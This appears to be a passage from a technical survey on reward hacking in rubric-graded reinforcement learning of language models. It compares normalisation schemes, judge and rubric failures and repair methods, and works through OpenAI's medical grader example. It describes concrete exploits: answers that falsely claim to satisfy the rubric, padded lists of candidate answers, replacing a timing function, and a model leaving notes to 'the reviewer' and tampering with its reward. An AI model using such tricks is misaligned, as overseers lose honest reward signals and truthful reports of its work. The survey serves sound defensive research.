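The remedy divides each criterion's score by its own standard deviation within the group before adding the scores together. A separate language model, which played no part in training, compared the trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. It preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time with separate normalisation and 35.6% with ordinary GRPO. Separate normalisation also did better for the other two base models, and for both models trained to translate into Chinese. This is good evidence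 of less gaming, although the readability score would still reward English text.

### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at NVIDIA, called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For each rollout, it calculates

A = w_1 × (s_1 − mean_1) / sd_1 + w_2 × (s_2 − mean_2) / sd_2 + …

where each mean and standard deviation (sd) covers one criterion's scores within the group. It then rescales the results over the whole training batch, so that adding more criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

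With two rollouts and two pass-or-fail criteria, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 if the first rollout passes neither criterion and the second passes one. It gives the same advantages if the second rollout passes both, because it divides by a standard deviation that is twice as large. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, but it can't recover every distinction. If every rollout passes exactly one of two equally weighted criteria, each rollout's two normalised scores cancel and all the advantages are still zero.

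On a task that required calling software tools, a small model trained with GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. These results are averaged over five runs. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not work on this task, because the model never learned the format.

For math problems, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and added another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was much easier than answering correctly. With both GRPO and GDPO, a small model earned almost the full length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell, though correctness recovered better with GDPO. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in 4, and it broke the length limit less often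 in all 15.

Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the models broke the limit. A gate that gave the length point only to correct answers had a much clearer effect. The table shows a seven-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with and without the gate.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
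| GRPO, length point always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length point always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate and the separate normalisation each added about three points to GRPO's accuracy, and together they added 7.5. Only the combination beat the untrained model. The gate also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable, so it makes sense to remove a bad trade before adjusting the weights.

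*Two is better than one* (2026) also supports separate normalisation, using a different pair of rewards. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the researchers normalised the rewards separately, but it peaked early and gradually declined when they added the rewards before normalising. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds a correction for correlated rewards and can be combined with GDPO, though its analysis doesn't guarantee an improvement over GDPO alone in every case.

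Normalising each criterion separately doesn't prevent double counting when criteria are correlated. If two of three criteria always rise and fall together and the third is independent, then by Ichihara and colleagues' formula the advantage has a correlation of 0.89 with each of the pair and 0.45 with the third. A rubric that rewards both "thorough" and "detailed" answers may in effect count length twice.

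Separate normalisation can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* showed that dividing a single reward by a small standard deviation makes updates noisier, and GDPO divides every criterion by its own standard deviation. If the scores with a spread of 0.05 in the earlier example differ only by chance, normalising them gives that chance variation the full weight of 0.7. It's therefore worth checking that small differences in a criterion's scores aren't due to chance before scaling them up.

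Another approach changes the weights during training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, point out that even an important criterion teaches the policy nothing when all rollouts meet it or all fail it. Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts currently differ and keeps the original weights for evaluation. It beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The advantage was smaller in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), where POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher on average.

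Both of those comparisons measured success with rubric scores, so they are evidence of faster learning but not of less gaming. POW3R could even help an exploit spread. When some rollouts exploit a criterion and others don't, that criterion separates them well, so POW3R would give it more weight.

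## How rubrics are gamed and how they are repaired

The scores on a rubric's criteria can mislead in two ways, whatever formula combines them. In a judge failure, the model that grades the answer (the judge) gives credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric failure, the answer meets the criteria but is still bad because they leave out something important.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge failure on a prompt that asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in statistical physics. The trained model replied that it had presented the derivation, written at least 7,000 words and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks for these claims. Another model's answer, which contained formulas, scored 0.648.

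*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of rubric failure. Asked for the capital of France, a model correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so a judge that applies it correctly gives the answer full marks. A better judge would make fewer mistakes in applying the rubric, but it would not fix this omission.

### How much is the judge's fault

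Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its answers. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges. On the untrained model's answers, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

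Every 25 steps, the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit were checked for the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These shares cover only new credit, and some of the improvement was real. In the medical run with the weaker judge, the panel's own score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising.

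The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the errors, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as naming three examples when the criterion also required an explanation of each. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the specific one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

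To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

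| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training. This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric.

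Comparing the runs gives a rough estimate of how much of the decline came from the weaker judge and how much from the rubric. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore reduced the decline by about 58% in medicine and 81% in science. Much of the remaining decline probably comes from the rubric, though the stronger judge also made mistakes.

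These figures are approximate. Each setting had only one training run. The instructions for the comparison without a rubric said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but it counts against the kind of answer that training produced. The panel is also an imperfect reference, since its members agreed with human experts only about as well as the stronger training judge did on a separate set of expert-marked answers.

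The study also offers a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely those answers become when they remove the rubric:

Δ = average per token of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In the main runs with the weaker judge, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, then levelled off or reversed. The training reward gave no such warning. Δ can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't identify the exploit.

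### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

The physics answer came from a model that Wang, Shi and colleagues trained in two stages. They first trained it to imitate example answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. They then trained it with GRPO against a judge. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

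The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each content criterion. The judge's new verdicts lowered the average score over all answers from 0.830 to 0.422, and a script that checked the quotations lowered it further to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognise many of the empty claims, but it hadn't originally been instructed to look for them.

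Using on-policy distillation as the first stage almost eliminated the problem. In this method, the smaller model writes its own answers, and the larger model, which can see the rubric, supplies probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the average from 0.894 to 0.889. The rubrics and the judge were the same, so the amount of gaming depended heavily on the starting policy. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the larger model's example answers contained claims of compliance, which the smaller model copied and training then reinforced.

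Removing the instruction to maximise the score led to a different exploit, in which the model wrote outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave this answer 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

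The stricter instructions are an easy repair, but the researchers used them only to grade answers the model had already written. A policy trained against the stricter judge might find another way to fool it.

### Checkable criteria and a judge that sees less

One way to reduce judge failures is to have the judge grade fewer criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, RLR³, that does this for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a number or the position of an object, a language model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge grades only the criteria that need interpretation. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the judge's own training data.

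The method also limits what the language model can see. The model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, because it might copy it. It never sees the image either, because it might solve the problem itself and credit the answer with that solution. The extracted value must also be something the answer states. If the model could return "true" for a claim such as "the answer correctly describes the man's hat", the program would only be confirming the model's judgment of the answer.

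To test these restrictions, Yu, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds. The last four columns show how often the grader wrongly gave credit.

| Grader | Accuracy on normal answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
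| No limits on what the model sees | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four graders did about equally well on normal answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them. The restrictions reduced false acceptances only modestly, and the full method still gave undeserved credit to 18% of answers written to fool it. The test used a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show how the grader would perform against a policy that keeps adapting.

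Training with RLR³ raised a model's average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training with a reward based only on the final answer raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because RLR³ also added detailed rubrics and a rule that essential criteria come first. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are somewhat inflated. RLR³ requires correct reference values, rubrics drafted by several leading models, and a judge trained on about 18,000 examples graded by such models.

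### Refining criteria with excellent answers

The other approach is to improve the rubric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a grader most needs to be accurate about the best answers. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is a policy that gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability and r is the reward. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 0.9 by about 55 times as much as that of an answer that scores 0.5. Errors near the top of the scale therefore have far more influence on the final policy.

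Suppose the original model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and a grader ranks them correctly except that it reverses the order of the top fifth. With a perfect grader, lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the average quality after training from 0.90 to 0.98. With the faulty grader, the average falls from 0.85 to 0.82. Reversing the bottom fifth instead would make almost no difference at either coefficient.

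This analysis assumes that the score depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally bad answers always get the same reward. That leaves out the typical exploit, a bad answer that scores far above equally bad ones. The theory is better at explaining why a rubric stops being useful once answers are good than how a policy games it.

In this method, a language model drafts a rubric and grades a pool of answers from stronger models. It then identifies what distinguishes the two highest-scoring answers and adds or refines criteria accordingly. Further rounds repeat this with the new top two. In the health experiment, a model trained with the initial rubrics beat a comparison model 21.7% of the time. This rose to 26.5% after one comparison of excellent answers and 34.4% after four comparisons that drew on a more diverse pool. Comparing two merely good answers gave only 22.4%.

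GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these contests. The researchers used one model for both roles to rule out differences in taste, but any flaw it misses in both roles would go unnoticed. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the better rubrics also reduced over-optimisation in longer runs. The main drawback is having to collect answers from stronger models, up to 16 per prompt in the most diverse version.

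### Attacking the rubric before training

Comparing excellent answers won't necessarily reveal how a terrible one could get full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for such answers directly. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has drafted from the question alone and repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes a complete answer that is meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the flaw.
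2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches this flaw and similar ones.
5. The judge confirms that the bad answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer model checks that the repair has preserved the other valid criteria.

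The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In the Paris example, the repaired rubric adds the factual check that the original lacked.

The researchers measured a rubric's accuracy by how often it gave the better of two answers the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% for the initial rubrics, 74.0% for the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%, and the repairs made the rubrics worse on two of the test sets. When the attacker wrote answers that passed the rubric but weren't deliberately bad, accuracy was 72.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from having the attacker write deliberately bad answers.

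When three models were trained on 2,000 real user questions, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On a test that corrects for answer length, the smallest model's win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% with the initial rubrics, 22.8% with *Chasing the Tail* and 24.3% with RubricArmor. For a larger model, *Chasing the Tail* was slightly ahead only before the length correction, which suggests that some of its advantage came from longer answers.

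This is indirect evidence about gaming, because the study didn't track how much of the training reward was undeserved. The same underlying model served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repair model, so it may have missed the same flaws in each role. An attack counts only if the answer gets full marks, so the method can miss padding that raises a score from 0.5 to 0.7. Each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but a developer does this only once, before training.

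### Criteria against known tricks

He, Li and colleagues (2025, *AdvancedIF*) trained a model to follow complicated instructions and saw it produce stray text and long evaluations of its own work that fooled the judge. They then added fixed criteria that penalise known tricks of this kind, alongside the criteria specific to each prompt.

The full system improved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 percentage points on a benchmark with prompts and rubrics written by human experts. That gain also reflects a judge trained on human gradings and a separate model for writing rubrics, so it doesn't measure the effect of the extra criteria alone. The approach takes little compute, but someone has to discover each trick and write a criterion for it. The same judge also has to detect the trick, and a judge that gives credit for an answer's self-praise may miss the violation.

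### Scoring a random subset of criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, typically 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. The method leaves the underlying rubric and the judge unchanged. All rollouts of a prompt are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. Removing criteria at random is meant to stop the policy from relying on any one criterion, such as "well organised", which it could otherwise satisfy on every prompt with the same template.

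Dropout doesn't make an exploit less profitable on average. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, w_k the weight of criterion k, and δ_k how far a rollout's score on that criterion lies above or below its group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout's advantage has

mean = (1 − f) × Σ w_k δ_k

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w_k² δ_k²

The mean shrinks by the same factor for every rollout, and GRPO's division removes that factor, but the noise depends on how many criteria a gain comes from. Suppose all the weights are 1 and f is 50%. One rollout gains 0.8 on a single criterion, and another gains 0.1 on each of eight. Both have a mean of 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the single-criterion gain and 0.14 for the other. The noisier signal may slow the spread of the single-criterion gain. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established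 mechanism.

A cheap judge graded models of three sizes as they trained on medical and scientific rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the models on separate benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

| Model and subject | Peak without dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
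| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, the weaker judge marked 89.5% of the science criteria as satisfied by the largest model's answers at step 600, but the stronger judge rejected nearly half of those. With 50% dropout, the weaker judge accepted 88.3%, and the stronger judge rejected about 39% of those.

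The science results are fairly convincing evidence of less gaming, since the gains are as large as seven points. The medical gains could be due to chance. The researchers ran 50% dropout twice on the 4B medical model. The first run averaged 26.2, but the second averaged 23.1, which is no better than the result without dropout. Nearly every other setting had only one run.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. In every row of the table, the ordinary run's peak score was higher than the dropout runs' later average, so a developer who could stop training at the right time would gain more than one who used dropout. Knowing when to stop requires a stronger judge or a warning sign such as the one from Mahmoud and colleagues, whereas dropout needs no extra judge calls.

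A variant called Block Dropout drops similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria all reward the same thing, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes that reward completely only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes it 50% of the time. Block Dropout beat the ordinary version by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. But the largest difference was again on the 4B medical model, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

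Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested a version of POW3R, the method that gives more weight to criteria on which rollouts currently differ. It scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, against 28.2 with no change. The lower score is consistent with POW3R strengthening exploits as they spread, but a 1.2-point gap between single runs is weak evidence.

### What each repair assumes

| Repair | Main target | What has to be true | Main cost |
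|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | Judge failure | Many criteria have a known correct value | Reference values and a specially trained judge |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Rubric failure | Differences between excellent answers reveal what matters | Answers from stronger models |
| RubricArmor | Rubric failure | The attacker finds the flaws that the policy would find | Several rounds of model calls per prompt |
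| Criteria against known tricks | Known exploits of the judge | The judge recognises the tricks | Finding the tricks and writing criteria |
| Rubric Dropout | Reliance on a few criteria | The exploit depends on a few criteria | Almost none |

Dropout would probably do little against the answers that falsely claimed to meet the rubric, because an answer that fools the judge on every criterion still scores well whichever criteria remain. RLR³ should catch the false claim on checkable criteria, because there is no value to extract. RubricArmor might find the trick if its attacker tried it, but changing the criteria may not help if the judge accepts whatever an answer claims about itself.

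The repairs act at different stages, so a developer could combine them, for instance by using RubricArmor to repair the criteria before training and dropout to vary them during training. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Whether more criteria close loopholes

A new criterion can close a loophole, but it also creates another way to earn reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues reproduce a rubric of 16 criteria for a simple question about the age when children commonly get an elbow injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another requires two names for the injury to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". The rubric also rewards brevity, but a policy can earn more by meeting the other criteria.

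Adding a criterion against padding may not change this. The medical rubrics in that study had about 30 criteria on average. If all have equal weight, a new one is worth 1/31 of the reward, or about 3%. Padding that violates it but satisfies two others still raises the reward by the value of one criterion. The new criterion needs much more weight, or a rule that violating it cancels the other points.

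A rubric also can't list every way an answer can be wrong. A check on the location of Paris would not catch a false founding date. A general criterion against false statements would cover both, but it would depend on the judge's knowledge of the facts.

The studies suggest that the content of the criteria matters more than their number. RubricArmor improved its rubrics while the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so it mostly rewrote criteria instead of adding them. *Chasing the Tail* did add criteria and improved results on an independent benchmark. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, long rubrics that mostly rewarded the presence of content produced answers that the panel judged worse overall.

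None of these studies varied only the number of criteria while measuring gaming independently. Mahmoud and colleagues propose some of the missing experiments, such as changing the balance of weights or adding targeted negative criteria. Until someone runs them, it is safer to make a vague criterion more precise, or to add a penalty larger than the reward from the exploit, before adding another item for the answer to mention.

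## The hardening cycle, worked through on one grader

Hardening means changing a grader or its environment so that a known or suspected exploit no longer earns reward. Developers mostly do it by hand, after something has gone wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes this routine of training, watching and editing as slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many designers lack.

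### The procedure

A more systematic version of the routine has seven steps:

1. Test the grader on ranked answers. Experts put a set of answers in order of quality, and the grader's scores should follow the same order.
2. Run a small training job, cheap enough to throw away.
3. Read the highest-scoring rollouts, by hand or with the tools that the next section covers.
4. Name the exploit. "The answers are too long" is too vague to act on. "The answer lists several treatments and gets credit if any of them matches" points to a repair.
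5. Change the grader or its environment.
6. Check the change against two saved collections. Exploits should now score low, and honest answers should score as they did before.
7. Retrain, and return to step 3.

The ranking test comes from OpenAI's grader guide. The saved collections grow with each cycle, so a developer will notice if a new repair reopens an old loophole. Developers can also generate some of the cases automatically. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, altered correct solutions in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong, then checked whether the grader distinguished the two.

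The honest answers used to check a patch need to be varied. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had a language model patch the grader for KernelBench, a benchmark on writing fast programs for graphics chips. They checked each patch against a single reference solution. The patches blocked every attack in their tests but also blocked a standard function that the task instructions recommend but the reference solution never uses. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 98% to zero without triggering any warning. Relaxing two of the defences restored it to 98%, and the attacks still failed.

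For step 5, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the edit by adding a learned correction g to the original reward:

repaired reward = original reward + g

The method learns g from people's preferences between rollouts of the trained policy and rollouts of a safe reference policy. It keeps g close to zero where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Elsewhere, it favours lowering the reward of the worse rollout over raising that of the better one. The experiments involved decision-making agents, not language models, but favouring lower rewards over higher ones also makes sense when editing a grader by hand, because a policy can exploit any new way to earn points.

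### Whether to restart training

After repairing the grader, a developer can continue from the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy's weights) or go back to one from before the exploit spread. Going back loses some training and any useful skills the policy learned in the meantime. Continuing is risky if the repair misses some versions of the exploit.

Suppose the repair catches 95% of them. At a checkpoint where the exploit makes up 1% of rollouts, the missed versions make up 0.05%, and fewer than 1% of groups of 16 contain one. At a checkpoint where the exploit has reached 84% of rollouts, as it did in the earlier example of a hard prompt, the missed versions make up 4.2% and about half of the groups contain one, so training would start to reinforce them almost immediately.

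Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, a model in training called Mythos Preview began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, and changed the environments. Anthropic reports no comparison run that continued from the later checkpoint, so the benefit of returning to the earlier one is unmeasured.

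The notes to the reviewer had spread to tasks whose graders may have been sound, and repairing one grader doesn't undo habits that the policy has carried over to other tasks. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes an extreme case, a large model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 environments it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. Every environment in that training mix was hackable, so the result doesn't indicate how much harm one bad grader would do, but it's a good reason not to build on a heavily hacked checkpoint. Such a checkpoint is still worth keeping as a source of exploits for step 6.

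### A medical task and its first grader

OpenAI's worked example from May 2025 covers most of this cycle. The model, o4-mini, reads a short patient description and a question, and must reply with exactly one phrase. OpenAI drew 100 training cases and 100 test cases at random from a public dataset and trusted the dataset's reference answers.

The first grader compared text:

reward = 0.85 × word similarity + 0.15 × exact match

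The reward stayed flat during training, which OpenAI attributes to a signal that wasn't rich enough. Some of the published scores support this explanation, because they depend more on spelling than on medicine.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gall stone ileus | gallstone ileus | 0.82 |
| pituitary adenoma | hypopituitarism | 0.48 |
| postinfectious glomerulonephritis | acute rheumatic fever | 0.22 |
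| hippocampus | amygdala | 0.18 |

This grader also had a loophole. Its similarity measure gives full marks to any answer that contains every word of the reference answer, so "amygdala or hippocampus" would have scored 0.85. That pair of guesses would have outranked the correct answer "gallstone ileus". A ranking test that included one such list of guesses would have exposed the problem before training.

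### The first model grader and the exploit

OpenAI then switched to a model grader, GPT-4.1, which started from zero and added or subtracted points.

| What the grader finds | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some words in common | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

Before training, OpenAI ran the grader on answers from the original o4-mini. It had another model, o3, judge whether better answers got higher scores, and revised the prompt until they did.

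During training, scores rose by as much as 20–30 percentage points, but clinical accuracy did not improve. The policy had learned to pad its single-phrase answer with synonyms, doses and entire treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", one response began "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin".

The points system explains why padding could pay. Suppose the policy's best single guess is right half the time and otherwise belongs to the right disease family, while a list of likely answers includes the right one 80% of the time. A correct phrase can earn all four bonuses, for a score of 1. A wrong phrase from the right family earns 0.35, and a list that includes the right answer earns everything except the points for exact wording, or 0.85. The average rewards are

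single guess: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675

list: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75

The ranking test had little chance of catching this, because it used answers from a model that had not yet learned to pad them. The hacked grader already had a continuous score and several weighted criteria, two of the features that developers hope will prevent gaming. Here, adding up the criterion scores helped the exploit raise the total.

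### The second model grader

OpenAI rewrote the grader's prompt with help from o3, drawing on answers from both the original model and the hacked one. The new grader assigns each answer to one of six clinical levels.

| Level | Relation to the reference | Clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same concept with a harmless modifier changed | 0.85 |
| 3 | Same disease or drug family, wrong type | 0.45 |
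| 4 | Same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
| 5 | Partly similar mechanism | 0.10 |
| 6 | Unrelated | 0.00 |

The reward is

0.90 × clinical score + 0.10 × spelling similarity

minus 0.05 if the answer leaves out an important adjective that the reference contains. Seven worked examples contrast answers at different levels.

An answer can now have only one level, so it can't earn points both as a synonym and as a member of the same family. The new spelling measure also falls as an answer gets longer. The aspirin answer has 47 characters, of which 7 match the reference, so its similarity is 0.15. But spelling is only a tenth of the score, so the answer would still get 0.78 if the grader put it at level 2.

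With that score, the single guess and the list in the earlier example would both average about 0.70. At level 3, the list would average only 0.42. The repair therefore depends on the model grader giving padded answers much lower scores, and the published prompt doesn't include that instruction. Its rules don't mention answers with several candidates, and none of its seven examples contains one. The closest example gives 0.825 to "riboflavin deficiency" when the reference is "riboflavin".

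The prompt also contradicts itself. It lists "acute" and "left" as harmless modifiers in one place and as critical ones in another. One example scores "pancreatitis" at 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis", although the adjective penalty should reduce this to 0.793. Checking a prompt's examples against its rules would catch such errors with little effort.

### What the medical result measures

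The published training job for the new grader starts from the original o4-mini, not the hacked model. OpenAI then used the same grader to score each model's three sets of answers to the 100 test cases.

| Model | Scores in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675, 0.676, 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721, 0.713, 0.724 | 0.719 |
| o3 | 0.649, 0.672, 0.714 | 0.678 |

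All three runs after training scored higher than all three before it, but the gain of about five points is modest. The scores for o3 varied by more than six points on the same cases. The trained model also used about four times as many reasoning tokens, averaging 1,820 compared with 424.

The larger problem is that the gain was measured with the same grader used in training, so it could reflect better medical answers, a better fit to what that grader rewards, or both. Scores on the old string grader barely improved, which OpenAI says it expected because that grader rewards wording. That leaves no independent measure of medical improvement.

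The chart of score distributions that OpenAI reads as evidence of stronger medical reasoning appears to show scores from the string grader. The errors listed from the same data include a score of 0.5525, exactly 0.85 × 0.65, whereas the new grader is supposed to round to three decimals. In the chart, 39 of the trained model's answers fall in the top two of ten score bands, compared with 46 of the original model's. If these are string-grader scores, training may have slightly lowered them.

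Some padding also survived. When the reference answer was "acute rheumatic fever", the trained model gave the disease followed by its cause and immune mechanism. OpenAI acknowledges some verbosity, though it often considered the longer answers more complete. It doesn't report how many answers were padded under either grader, so the example doesn't show how much the repair reduced the exploit. Counting the answers with more than one candidate before training, after training with the first model grader, and after training with the second would have given a rough estimate. Having physicians mark a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer would have been better.

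OpenAI also suspected that some reference answers were wrong, because the trained model and o3 sometimes both scored zero on the same case. It recommends having an expert correct such cases before spending more on training.

### Four kinds of repair

OpenAI repaired the grader by rewriting the criterion. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* groups ways to make an environment more robust into improving the reward, limiting what the model can do, and changing the tasks. Detection rules are worth treating separately from other improvements to the reward because they target the exploit without changing how the grader measures good work.

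The table applies the four repairs to padded medical answers and to a timing exploit that Zhong and colleagues describe. KernelBench timed programs with an ordinary Python function. A submission could replace that function with one that always returned zero and so appear infinitely fast.

| Repair | Padded medical answers | Timing exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the criterion | Give no credit for more than one candidate | Give no credit for speeds beyond what the hardware allows |
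| Remove the opportunity | Accept only one entry from a fixed list of terms | Measure time in a process that the program can't change |
| Add a detection rule | Flag answers longer than ten words | Flag programs that replace the timing function |
| Change the task | Ask for a ranked list and grade only the first entry | Choose programs that the policy can already speed up honestly |

Rewriting works if the new wording addresses why the exploit earns reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations of how societies close loopholes in their rules. In five simulations that were extended to 100 rounds of patching, new loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches addressed only the visible form of an exploit, so later versions complied with the patch's wording but used the same mechanism. For rubrics, *CARE* recommends rewriting a criterion that contains a loophole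 and adding a new criterion only when the rubric doesn't cover the behaviour at all.

Removing the opportunity for an exploit can work even when the grader wouldn't recognise the exploit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), such changes cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts while task success stayed at about 83%. This repair is harder when an exploit uses the same channel as an honest answer. For example, a developer can block a program's access to a timer, but can't block a policy from writing text, because it needs text to answer.

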